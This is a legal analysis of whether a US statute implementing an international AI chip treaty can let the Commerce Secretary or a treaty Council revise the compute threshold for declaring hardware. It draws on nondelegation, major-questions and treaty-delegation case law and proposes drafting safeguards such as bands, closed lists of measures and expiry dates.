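The current test dates from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the President to adjust import duties to equalize production costs in the United States and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, and an importer objected that only Congress could set a tax. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the duty. It held that Congress may let an official make binding rules if it gives him an "intelligible principle" to follow, and that equalizing costs was such a principle.

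Justice Elena Kagan explained in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the test now requires Congress to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the official's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether he has obeyed. An official whose decisions affect the whole economy needs more guidance than one who decides, for instance, which grain stores count as "country elevators". A chip threshold falls somewhere between, because it is a single technical definition but determines who must open a data center to inspectors.

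The Court has found the guidance inadequate only twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress let the President ban shipments of certain oil without giving him any policy or criterion for doing so. In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, he could approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry, with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy. Since then the Court has upheld instructions to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to regulate in the "public interest". It reads such phrases in light of the whole statute.

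"Conform to the annex" is much more precise than any of these. A court could check the Secretary's work by comparing two numbers.

### When the official's list defines a crime

The threat of prison might mean that Congress must give an official more specific guidance when his rule defines a crime. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby argued this after federal agents searched their house and found a working laboratory, where they were making a stimulant called Euphoria. The Drug Enforcement Administration had recently put Euphoria on Schedule I, using a power to list dangerous drugs temporarily without the ordinary procedure. This power is separate from the treaty clause in section 811(d).

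In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a unanimous Court declined to settle that point because the statute would have passed a stricter test anyway. Before listing a drug, the Attorney General had to find that doing so was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". He also had to weigh the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health, give 30 days' notice, and consider comments from the health secretary. The listing lapsed after a year unless he extended it by six months, and a defendant could challenge it at trial.

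The chip clause requires none of these steps. But they mattered in *Touby* because they limited the Attorney General's discretion, and the Secretary has no discretion over the number. If the Court required more specific guidance for crimes, "shall conform" would probably suffice, but a power to revise the threshold "as the Secretary considers appropriate", with prison for violators, probably would not.

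In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Kagan relied on the difference between a choice and a duty. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register wherever they live. It gave the Attorney General "the authority to specify the applicability" of its requirements to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. Herman Gundy had pleaded guilty in Maryland in 2005 to sexually assaulting a minor. He moved to New York after his release and did not register, and a federal court convicted him. He argued that Congress had let the country's chief prosecutor decide whether the law applied to him.

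Kagan, writing for four justices, concluded from the law's purpose and history that the Attorney General had to register all of these people as soon as it was feasible. His discretion extended only to timing, and that easily satisfied the test. Justice Samuel Alito provided the fifth vote to uphold the conviction, but wrote that he would reconsider the test if a majority were willing. (Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part.)

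Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He found nothing in the text that required the Attorney General to register anyone, and he thought courts had stretched the 1928 phrase far beyond its original meaning. Under his approach, Congress must settle the policy itself and may then let an official fill in the details. Congress may also make a rule depend on a fact that an official finds, or assign the executive matters that already fall partly within its own constitutional power.

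### Numbers, changing technology and outside advice

*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share every quarter. For the first quarter of 2022, it chose 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress had to fix the rate or cap the total.

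The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Kagan pointed out that a law letting the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test, even though a law with strict limits in words would fail it. The statute allows the agency to collect what is "sufficient" for the subsidies, and she read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. "Conform" also sets a limit in both directions. If the annex gives a limit of eight, the Secretary cannot choose sixteen or four.

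Her discussion of changing technology is even more useful for chips. Congress described the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC must redefine from time to time. The challengers objected that this let the agency rewrite its own mandate. Kagan called such an instruction "near-inevitable", because a program that guaranteed a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change which services it subsidized, but only by applying Congress's fixed criteria that a service be essential, affordable and already widely used.

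A chip statute would also need criteria to let the Secretary set the threshold. An instruction to "keep the threshold up to date" doesn't specify the threshold's purpose. Congress could tell her to cover any cluster able to complete a prohibited training run within two years, which is about what sixteen H100s can do under the draft treaty's assumptions. She could then lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and a court could review her calculations.

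Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, replied that the companies' rate had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change in the statute. The majority answered that the total charge, adjusted for inflation, had grown only from $7.4 billion in 1999 to $8.4 billion in 2024. Commerce would have difficulty making a similar argument if the limit fell from sixteen H100s to two, because the law would then cover owners who had never been subject to it before.

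The majority also declined to rule on two looser provisions, which let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. The decision would therefore offer little support for a chip statute whose definition ended with "and such other hardware as the Secretary may designate."

A private nonprofit company helps the FCC calculate the fund's needs by estimating expenses and adding up the carriers' projected revenues. The challengers called this an unlawful transfer of government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a later law under which boards of producers only proposed prices and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The company is in the same position as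 those boards, because its figures have no effect until the FCC adopts them. This is true however often the FCC agrees with the figures. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule about private bodies.

The Commerce Department could therefore ask a private laboratory to measure a new chip's TPP, or an industry panel to advise on which processors count as AI chips, as long as an official makes the decision. A statute that made the panel's list law unless the Secretary objected would be riskier. The FCC's published rate is similarly "deemed approved" after 14 days, but Kagan stressed that the agency has by then reviewed the figures and issued the rate itself.

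The appeals court had also struck down the arrangement on the theory that Congress's grant to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The justices rejected this too, because one doctrine prevents agencies from legislating and the other prevents private parties from governing, so coming close to violating both does not add up to a violation. Chip owners would probably try a version of the theory against a Secretary who depends on a treaty body. The ruling would help the government, though it concerned a private company that the FCC controls, and no American official controls the treaty body.

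Kavanaugh agreed with the decision but suggested that a stricter test might apply when Congress gives power to an agency whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. His concern was that voters can hold a President responsible for what a cabinet secretary does, but less easily for such an agency. That is a reason to give the updating power to the Secretary of Commerce instead of, say, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members have statutory protection against dismissal.

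### The tariff ruling and major questions

An official can exceed even a valid delegation. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President, after declaring an emergency, "regulate" the importation of property in which foreigners have an interest. President Trump relied on that word in 2025 to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs.

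The Court interpreted the act and did not strike down a delegation. All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an official can exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. Under that doctrine, the Court refused in 2023 to treat a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

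After this decision, the emergency act would give little help to a President who wanted to carry out a chip treaty without a new statute. The Court did not define the limits of the power over imports, so it left alone the Commerce Department's existing restrictions on chemical imports. But the act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an American company that bought its H100s outright would normally fall outside it. Other old statutes would raise a similar doubt. Roberts thought it significant that no President had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years, and a judge could say the same of an export law that officials suddenly used to regulate the ownership of computers.

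A new statute that orders the Secretary to revise a threshold clearly authorizes her to change the number, but a revision that transformed the law's reach could be open to challenge. If the threshold fell as algorithms improved, it could eventually cover ordinary gaming computers. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, even though nicotine seemed to fit the statute's definition of a drug. A court might likewise decide that a Congress concerned with data centers had not meant to regulate millions of households. The government would have a good argument based on the word "shall", which makes revision mandatory, and a better one if Congress had stated how low the threshold could go.

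### Whether foreign affairs loosens the rules

The government would also argue that a treaty threshold is a matter of foreign policy, where courts have accepted broader delegations. Its main authority is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed the ban, and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. A year after the two 1935 decisions, the Court upheld the law and suggested that the limits on delegation are looser in "foreign or external affairs" than in domestic ones.

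Kavanaugh defends this view. He wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the nondelegation doctrine has a more limited role in national security and foreign policy, because the President has powers of his own there and must respond to changing threats. In the tariff case he would have exempted foreign affairs statutes from the major questions doctrine, even when the President's action had significant effects at home. His approach would treat the chip clause more leniently. *Curtiss-Wright* offers some support, since it was a criminal case against an American company over sales made in the United States.

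Gorsuch reads the case much more narrowly. The law covered one class of goods and two countries, and the President had to make a finding after consulting other American governments. In his concurrence in the tariff case, Gorsuch accepted extra leeway only where the Constitution gives the President independent power. The law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith took the same position in 2024. Gorsuch argued that a test based on whether the President had a foreign policy purpose would also cover climate change and pandemics. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends the objection to technology policy, which also has an international side, and argues that the category would cover everything.

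Roberts, with Gorsuch and Barrett, rejected a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine for tariffs but left open whether one might apply to other powers. The three justices who did not rely on the doctrine had no reason to discuss exceptions to it. So there is no majority for or against such an exception, and Del Terzo was right to call the doctrine's future "far from settled" in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026).

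The case for applying the exception to a rule for domestic chip owners is weak. The President can use his own powers to negotiate a threshold, instruct the American delegate how to vote and enter an objection. But he has no independent power to order an American company to declare its servers, and *Medellín* held that he cannot turn a treaty obligation of this kind into domestic law by himself. Controls on exporting chips are more closely tied to diplomacy, so a court that followed Gorsuch might allow the Secretary more freedom over export thresholds than over a duty to declare hardware. Congress could put the two powers in separate sections so that a court ruling against one would not endanger the other.

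Thomas would probably draw the line in a similar place for a different reason. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, he argued in his tariff dissent that the nondelegation doctrine does not apply to foreign commerce. But Gorsuch writes in his concurrence that Thomas would still bar Congress from delegating rules that set the conditions for taking away life, liberty or property. A threshold that determines whether a chip owner can go to prison looks like such a rule, so Thomas might apply the doctrine in full to the company with two servers, even though he would let Congress delegate the tariff power.

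### Four wordings under two tests

The current test is whether Congress guided the Secretary, and by that standard "shall conform" is about as safe as a delegation can be. Under Gorsuch's test, the result depends on whether the threshold is a detail or part of the policy. His tariff concurrence describes an 1815 statute that helps the government, in which Congress repealed certain shipping duties against any country once the President was satisfied that the country had abolished its own. American law changed because of a foreign government's decision, and the President only had to establish a fact. A Secretary who confirms that the annex now contains the number eight does something similar.

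But Congress wrote both outcomes into the 1815 law, so a foreign government could only determine which one applied. The chip clause lets the treaty body decide what the new rule says as well as when it takes effect. Lowering the threshold from sixteen chips to eight might count as a detail, but lowering it to a fraction of one chip would decide whether the law governs data centers or home computers, which is the sort of choice Gorsuch thinks Congress must make.

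| Wording of the clause | Current test | Gorsuch's test |
|---|---|---|
| "The Secretary may revise the threshold" | At risk, unless the rest of the statute supplies a purpose and limits | Would very probably fail |
| "The Secretary may revise the threshold as necessary to cover any cluster able to complete a prohibited training run within two years" | Would survive | Has a fair chance, because Congress chose the policy and she applies it to the facts |
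| "The Secretary shall revise the threshold to conform to the annex" | Would survive as a delegation to the Secretary | At risk, because Congress did not choose the number |
| The same, if she finds that the change is in force and the number is within a range set by Congress | Would survive | The best chance of the four |

The second wording does better under Gorsuch's test than the third, even though it gives the Secretary more to decide. But it could put the United States in breach of the treaty if she calculated ten when the treaty required eight. The fourth wording avoids that problem as long as the treaty's number stays within the range.

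Gorsuch currently lacks the votes to replace the 1928 test. Roberts joined his dissent in 2019 but was in Kagan's majority in 2025, and Kavanaugh wrote separately that year to defend the test. However, the challengers in *Consumers' Research* had not asked the Court to replace it, and *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay on the Cato Institute's website, argues that no precedent prevents the justices from striking down a statute in a future case. A chip treaty might have to last for decades, through several changes of justices. Congress could protect the statute against a new majority by adding a few lines that require a finding and set a range.

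## Can a treaty body's decision be United States law?

Under all four of those wordings, an American official revises the number. If a statute instead refers to the treaty annex as amended, no American official has to act before the company with two servers must declare them. If a judge asked where the new limit of eight came from, the prosecutor could cite only the statute's reference to the annex and a vote in the Council.

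No American court has squarely decided whether Congress can give a treaty body's decisions the force of domestic law. The D.C. Circuit came close in 2006, in the methyl bromide case, but avoided the constitutional question. Congress probably can do it if the statute is explicit, the power is narrow and the United States can block a change. One version of the draft chip treaty comes much closer to meeting those conditions than the other.

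### The objection, step by step

Opponents of such a statute can argue as follows:

1. The new limit is federal law, because a court will fine or imprison the company for ignoring it.
2. The people who chose the limit do not answer to Congress or the President, who can neither appoint nor dismiss them.
3. The Constitution provides two main ways to make such a rule. Both houses of Congress can pass a bill and present it to the President, or the President can make a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Council's vote was neither.
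4. So either Congress has given away its legislative power, or the Council has amended the treaty without the Senate.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that let one house of Congress reverse the Attorney General's decision to let an immigrant stay, because the reversal bypassed the procedure for passing bills. A council made up mostly of foreign governments seems to have a weaker claim to change the law than the House of Representatives. Defenders of the statute would reply that both houses and the President approved the reference, and that the Council only determines what the reference covers.

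A related objection rests on the Appointments Clause, under which the President appoints "Officers of the United States", the senior ones with the Senate's consent. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be such an officer, so election commissioners chosen by congressional leaders could not write binding rules. The law professor John Yoo argued in 1998 that the Chemical Weapons Convention violated this clause because its international staff would exercise power in the United States without a presidential appointment. The argument applies to a chip treaty's inspectors, and arguably to its Council, since writing binding rules was one of the powers at issue in *Buckley*.

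### *NRDC v. EPA*

In February 2003 the United States asked the parties to the Montreal Protocol for permission to use about ten thousand metric tons of methyl bromide for sixteen purposes it considered critical. The parties deadlocked that November but agreed at a special meeting in March 2004. In Decision Ex.I/3 they granted 8,942 tons of critical uses and wrote that governments "should ensure" that they applied the conditions on new production in the earlier Decision IX/6. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued because it believed EPA had ignored those conditions.

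The judges first dismissed the case without reaching those decisions, because NRDC had not shown that the extra production would harm its members. On rehearing, they considered a person's added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer, which EPA put at 1 in 129,000 and an industry expert put at 1 in 200,000. They inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer as a result, which was enough to let the group sue. A chip company facing prosecution would not have to make this showing. After oral argument, the judges had also asked both sides for further briefs on whether a federal court could enforce the treaty parties' decisions.

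Judge Randolph, writing for the court, concluded that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". He called the critical-use clause an "agreement to agree", which courts usually don't enforce even in a contract, and he found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that the parties' later agreements would bind domestic courts. He also relied on the parties' conduct. When they met to set the 2006 exemptions, after EPA's rule took effect, they neither rebuked the United States nor started the Protocol's procedure for violations.

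Randolph chose this reading partly because of his concern about delegation. If the decisions were law, he wrote, Congress had either "delegated lawmaking authority to an international body" or authorized treaty amendments without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Courts prefer a plausible reading of a statute that avoids a serious constitutional question, so he did not have to decide whether such a delegation would be invalid.

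Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, a student comment in the Wisconsin International Law Journal, criticized Randolph's comparison with a fuel-saving treaty and a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Cotter argued that the imaginary treaty gave nobody power over speed limits, whereas the Protocol banned methyl bromide and left the exceptions to the parties. This answers the example well, but Cotter also relied on the Protocol's statement that decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". That statement applies to adjustments, and the lawsuit did not concern one.

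Judge Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He thought two points decided the case: the Protocol did not suggest that the parties' agreements would bind domestic courts, and the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous words in it. He did not repeat the warning about delegation. He also rejected Randolph's closest precedent, a 1988 ruling. In that case, Americans had tried to stop Congress from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua after the International Court of Justice condemned American support for them. Edwards explained that their claim failed because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and Congress had not overridden the Protocol.

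He thought a 1975 case about a terrorist attack at an airport was more similar. Passengers could recover damages under an aviation treaty only if they had been "embarking", and the court used a later agreement among airlines to help decide what the word covered. Under this approach, a Council decision that a particular gaming card is an "AI chip" could influence an American judge without being law, because the treaty's definition is vague. A decision to replace sixteen with eight couldn't influence a judge this way, because the number sixteen is unambiguous.

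### What the ruling left open

The D.C. Circuit did not rule on the Clean Air Act's reference to adjustments, because both sides agreed that the two decisions were not adjustments. It noted that the treaty's parties had added the current methyl bromide article by adjustment in 1997, and it applied that article without asking whether an adjustment could be law. This is weak support for an automatic reference, because nobody had raised the question and Congress had itself endorsed the new schedule in 1998.

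A vote to lower a chip limit would be more like an adjustment than like the conditions on critical uses. The law professor John Knox discussed adjustments in a comment on *NRDC v. EPA*, a post by another professor, Duncan Hollis, on the law blog Opinio Juris. Knox argued that a court could not call adjustments political commitments, because the Protocol makes them binding. If someone sued EPA for violating one, the judges would have to face the constitutional problem they had avoided.

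Commentators disagreed about how much the court had decided. Julian Ku, a law professor whose work Randolph had cited, wrote on the blog Opinio Juris that the court had rejected what it "suggested would be an impermissible delegation". Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the American delegation in 2003 and 2004, objected that most commentators had overlooked how the court avoided the delegation question. He also thought the court had missed a third possibility, that a decision can bind the United States internationally even if no American court will enforce it. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force.

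The possibility Hollis raises would work for most treaty decisions, but not for a chip statute that makes the Council's number part of a criminal offense, because a court must either enforce the number or acquit.

### *Medellín v. Texas*

Edwards left open whether an international tribunal's judgment binds American courts when the United States has promised to abide by it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a bare promise to comply, like the one in the United Nations Charter, does not make the judgment binding on those courts.

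Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the President and the Senate had always regarded defying the international court as an option, since the United States could veto any response in the UN Security Council. Automatic enforcement would remove that option. An automatic reference to the chip annex would do the same, because the new limit would bind the company before anyone in Washington had decided whether to accept it.

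But Roberts also said he was not suggesting that treaties could never give a tribunal's judgment domestic effect, and he noted that Congress had already done so by statute for some tribunals' decisions. Under one such law, American courts enforce certain arbitrators' awards in disputes between foreign investors and governments as if they were final judgments of a state court. This example gives a chip statute only a little support, because an award settles one dispute between parties who agreed to arbitrate, while a chip limit applies to every owner in the country, including those who opposed the treaty.

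*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review (2012), treats *Medellín* as a sign that the Supreme Court is at least skeptical of giving power to international bodies. It quotes Justice Scalia, who asked at oral argument whether the President and the Senate could take away the Court's responsibility to decide what American treaty obligations are. A Council that changes a number in the treaty's definition doesn't interpret the treaty, so it wouldn't take that responsibility from the Court. The objection would be that it had taken over Congress's job.

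### Adopting another legislature's future law

Defenders of an automatic reference have a much better precedent in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). Federal law defines few ordinary crimes for places such as military bases, so Congress adopted the criminal law of the surrounding state. From 1948 it adopted that law as it stood on the day of the offense, including any changes the state made after 1948. Prosecutors charged Sharpnack with sex crimes against two boys at an air force base in Texas, relying on Texas statutes that dated from 1950, two years after Congress voted.

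The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It reasoned that Congress could have re-adopted state law every year, or even every day, to keep federal law current, and could therefore adopt future changes in advance. It described this as a continuing adoption by Congress instead of a delegation to the states. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented because he thought Congress had to decide for itself what conduct should be a federal crime.

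Almost the same argument applies to the Council as to the Texas legislature. Congress could pass a new chip statute after every Council vote, so it can adopt the results in advance. *Sharpnack* also weakens the Appointments Clause objection, because it allowed a federal court to imprison a man under a law written by Texas legislators, who were not officers of the United States.

The comparison has two weak points. First, Texas is part of the United States, and its legislators answer to American voters. Second, they wrote the laws for Texas, where they and their constituents had to follow them, and the air base got the same rules as its neighbors. The Council would make rules for American companies directly. The same limit would bind its other members, which is some protection, but a government with no large data centers could vote to lower the limit and lose almost nothing. The protection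 would be stronger if only the United States and China voted, because both have large AI industries that the limit would restrict.

In "Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law" (2008), the law professor Michael Dorf accepted that a legislature can have good reasons to adopt another's law as it changes, such as saving effort or solving a problem that neither can solve alone. But he regarded this as a delegation of power. He argued that the harder the delegation is to revoke, in law or in practice, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty and the greater the loss to democracy.

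Congress could easily revoke the 1948 law because Texas had no treaty right to insist on it. Congress could also repeal a law that automatically adopts the treaty's chip definition at any time, and American courts would follow the repeal, but the United States would still owe the other parties compliance with the treaty. It would have to withdraw, persuade the other parties to change the limit, or violate the treaty.

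### Should courts apply a stricter test?

The Harvard note argues that courts should judge a delegation to an international body by the test they use for domestic agencies, which requires only that Congress supply an intelligible principle. If the objection is that someone other than Congress is making law, it shouldn't matter whether the lawmaker is domestic or international.

According to the note, Ku argued in 2000 that international organizations lack the democratic legitimacy of American agencies, and that Congress cannot supply it by consenting to a delegation outside the Constitution's formal structure. In 2006 he proposed that courts enforce such a delegation only if Congress had stated it with exceptional clarity. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 for a milder rule, a presumption that delegations in treaties have no domestic effect by themselves.

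A statute that covered hardware "under the treaty annex as amended" should overcome Bradley's presumption, because Congress itself would have given the amendments domestic effect. It might also satisfy Ku's demand for clarity, particularly if it named the Council and the voting procedure. It would not remove his deeper objection to who makes the rule. Edward Swaine, whose article the D.C. Circuit cited alongside Ku's, defended international delegations in 2004 partly by arguing that they can spread power instead of concentrating it in the federal government. That is true, but it may not reassure a company that wants the rule made by officials American voters can remove.

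In reply to Ku, the note argues that American control over international bodies is often stronger than it looks. The methyl bromide exemptions required every party's consent, so the President could block any of them, which is more control than he has over some domestic agencies. An organization that wants to keep the United States as a member also has reason to consider American views, and Congress can keep the country out of a body it doesn't trust. The note supports its comparison with a 1935 decision that let Congress protect agency heads from dismissal by the President. The Supreme Court has narrowed that decision since 2012, so the President's limited control over domestic agencies is now a less convincing justification for limited control over international bodies.

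The example of the exemptions doesn't cover the Protocol's adjustments, which can bind the United States against its vote. The note acknowledges in a footnote that majority voting is a problem, because a court could reasonably find that a treaty body has no intelligible principle if the treaty lets some of its members amend it and sets no limits on their power.

Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle, by contrast, argued in "The Myth of International Delegation" (2008) that the United States has rarely delegated anything important to an international body, so critics had little reason for alarm. Their argument is reassuring about existing treaties, but a chip treaty would be one of the rare important cases. According to the Harvard note, they did see a potential threat to sovereignty in organizations such as the International Monetary Fund, where a treaty can be amended without unanimous consent.

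Some scholars prefer a procedural safeguard. According to the note, John McGinnis suggested that Congress and the President should be able to delegate power to international bodies only through the Treaty Clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He thought American voters know less about what happens in Geneva than in Washington, so they cannot easily punish politicians for bad delegations. The note argues that voters need not understand an organization to blame the people who gave it power. This is probably right for chips, because owners who suddenly had to admit inspectors would quickly complain to Congress.

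A chip treaty that the Senate approved, followed by a statute that both houses passed, would meet McGinnis's condition. It would also answer most of the claim that the Council had amended the treaty without the Senate, because senators would have approved the procedure for changing the number and the statute would give each new number domestic force. Hollis made much the same point about the ozone decisions, arguing that they didn't need the Senate's consent if a statute or an existing treaty authorized them.

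### The draft treaty's vote and emergency order

The draft chip treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be hard to defend, because *Article III* gives the United States one vote among fifteen and no veto. Congress could say in advance that it adopts whatever the majority decides, and *Sharpnack* would give prosecutors a respectable argument. But they would be unable to argue that the President could have stopped the change, since the United States might have voted against the limit it was enforcing with prison sentences.

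The treaty also sets a weak standard for ordinary changes. The Director-General proposes new definitions "as necessary to implement" most of the treaty's main articles. A court applying the current test might accept that standard because the treaty's aim of preventing superintelligence is clear. The Council's power to approve the proposals has no stated limit. A majority could lower the figure to one H100 or less, and an opponent could cite the Harvard note's footnote against a statute that adopted the new figure.

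The placement of the number adds to the difficulty. *Article XIV* of the same draft requires every party's acceptance for amendments, which it defines as revisions to the treaty's "main body and Articles", but lets the Council change "specific definitions" by majority. The figure of sixteen falls under both rules because it is a definition in the main body, so a company could argue that replacing it was an amendment and that the majority vote was invalid. Putting the figure in an annex would remove that argument and make it easier to show that the Senate had approved a power to revise technical details.

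The thirty-day emergency order has an even weaker claim to be United States law. The Director-General can issue it alone, and the United States has no vote until the Council considers whether to keep it. The Council appoints and recalls the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, so ten members could choose someone whom the United States opposed, and the President could not dismiss that person. The Appointments Clause objection is clearest here. The power to repeal would not help much, since Congress would rarely pass a bill before the order lapsed.

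The order does have a stated condition, that "inaction poses a security risk", and it lasts only a short time, which limits the harm. The Supreme Court accepted temporary drug listings in *Touby*, but an American official made those, under much tighter conditions. A court would probably uphold a conviction based on the Director-General's order only if it treated the order as a condition that Congress had adopted in advance, and even then the breadth of "security risk" would trouble it.

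The agreement Scher and colleagues propose is easier to defend because the United States and China each have a veto, so no emergency change could last beyond thirty days without American consent. The text is less clear about whether the veto applies during those thirty days. The general veto appears to cover emergency orders from the start, but the emergency clause mentions it only for the later approval. If the President can veto an order on its first day, voters can fairly hold him responsible for letting it stand.

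A veto gives the President control. Congress could still complain that he and a foreign government were making criminal law together, but the arrangement is much closer to an ordinary delegation to the executive, which courts judge by asking whether Congress gave enough guidance. Congress could also require the Senate to confirm the American representative, so that an officer of the United States would cast the vote.

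The power to leave is a less convincing safeguard in this version. During the 12-month notice period, a government must place its covered chip clusters under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Even after withdrawing, it could still face "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence, and the proposal includes the possible use of force. By Dorf's measure this comes close to giving up sovereignty, because Congress could repeal the domestic rule quickly, but the country would lose its largest AI data centers if it left the treaty.

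## Writing in limits, checks and notice

A veto in the treaty body would protect American companies only if the President chose to use it. Congress can write further protections into the implementing statute that would apply whoever was President. Many of them would delay a new threshold, which matters if the appropriate threshold falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume. At that rate, a limit of eight H100s that waited 60 days for Congress would need to be about 6.7 by the time it took effect, or about 4.7 after 180 days.

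### A band for the number

Congress could let the domestic threshold follow the annex only within a band, for example from sixteen H100-equivalents down to four (253,440 to 63,360 TPP). If the Council voted for eight, the domestic threshold would follow with no further vote in Congress, but if it voted for two, the domestic threshold would stop at four. A treaty body could then never extend the law to home computers, and prosecutors could tell a court that Congress had approved every threshold that might apply to the company. The band causes no delay as long as the treaty's threshold stays inside it.

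But the treaty's limit might soon fall outside the band. If the limit falls threefold each year, it will go from sixteen to four in about 15 months. At the slower factor of 1.5, which the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests, that would take nearly three and a half years. A band wide enough for ten years at the faster rate would need a floor of about 4 TPP, far below the score of a new phone. Once the treaty's number fell below the floor, officials would be unable to follow it, as they were with the 10 percent minimum for chemical mixtures.

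In April 1997 the U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Condition 22 set a more flexible kind of limit, capping the annual American contribution to the convention's organization at $25 million, which officials adjust every three years for consumer prices. The President can generally exceed the cap only if he certifies a serious need and both houses of Congress pass a joint resolution, which he signs like any other law. (For up to ten years he could also pay extra for verification.) The floor of a chip band could similarly fall by a set factor each year, with a joint resolution required to lower it further. The spending cap is easier to administer, though, because the government measures inflation but has no official index of algorithmic progress.

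Another option is to limit the speed of change, for example by carrying over no more than one halving into domestic law in any twelve months. This would give companies some protection from a steep drop, but after three years the domestic limit could be no lower than two, while keeping up with the threefold trend would require 0.6.

### A closed list of measures

Congress could also fix the measure in statute, so that officials could change the TPP threshold but not replace TPP with, say, electricity use. It did this for computers in 1997. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes a law that made exporters notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a group of countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The President could raise the threshold,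 but Congress had named the measure, "composite theoretical performance", in the statute.

A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already called that measure a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would like to end the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but kept them because the statute required them. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

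A government review that year concluded that the measure had been "unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology", according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The measure treated machines built from cheap microprocessors much the same as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more to national security. Wassenaar Arrangement members approved a replacement, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April, more than ten years after the study.

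McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the new measure might also need approval from Congress, since the law required reports in MTOPS. Officials later used the new measure under the same act. When the Wassenaar members raised the computer threshold in December 2015, the President reported the new level to Congress on 1 June 2016, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* explains, and the bureau then changed the American rules to match. This is probably the closest American precedent for bringing an internationally agreed computing threshold into domestic rules after a report to Congress. But the change relaxed a control, so exporters had no reason to challenge a generous reading of the statute. A chip owner facing prison under a measure that Congress never listed would challenge that reading, and might well win.

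A list of two or three measures, such as TPP, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips, should last longer than TPP alone. It causes no delay until designers find an important feature that isn't on the list.

A stated purpose, such as catching any cluster able to finish a prohibited training run within two years, helps guide how officials use such a list. A court could judge whether adding memory bandwidth served that purpose. But if the statute also requires the definition to match the annex, the company could also defend itself by arguing that the treaty's number is lower than the purpose requires. The statute should therefore make the purpose a guide for choices left to the Secretary, not a test of the treaty's number.

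### Expiry dates

An expiry date lets officials make emergency changes immediately and justify them later. The domestic limit could end on the day the Director-General's order lapses, or after 60 days at the latest, much as the temporary drug listings in *Touby* ended unless the government made them permanent. Since the draft treaty leaves open whether the Director-General may repeat a lapsed order, Congress should provide that a repeated order has no domestic effect until the Council has voted. The drawback of expiry is that owners may pay to comply with a limit that ends a month later.

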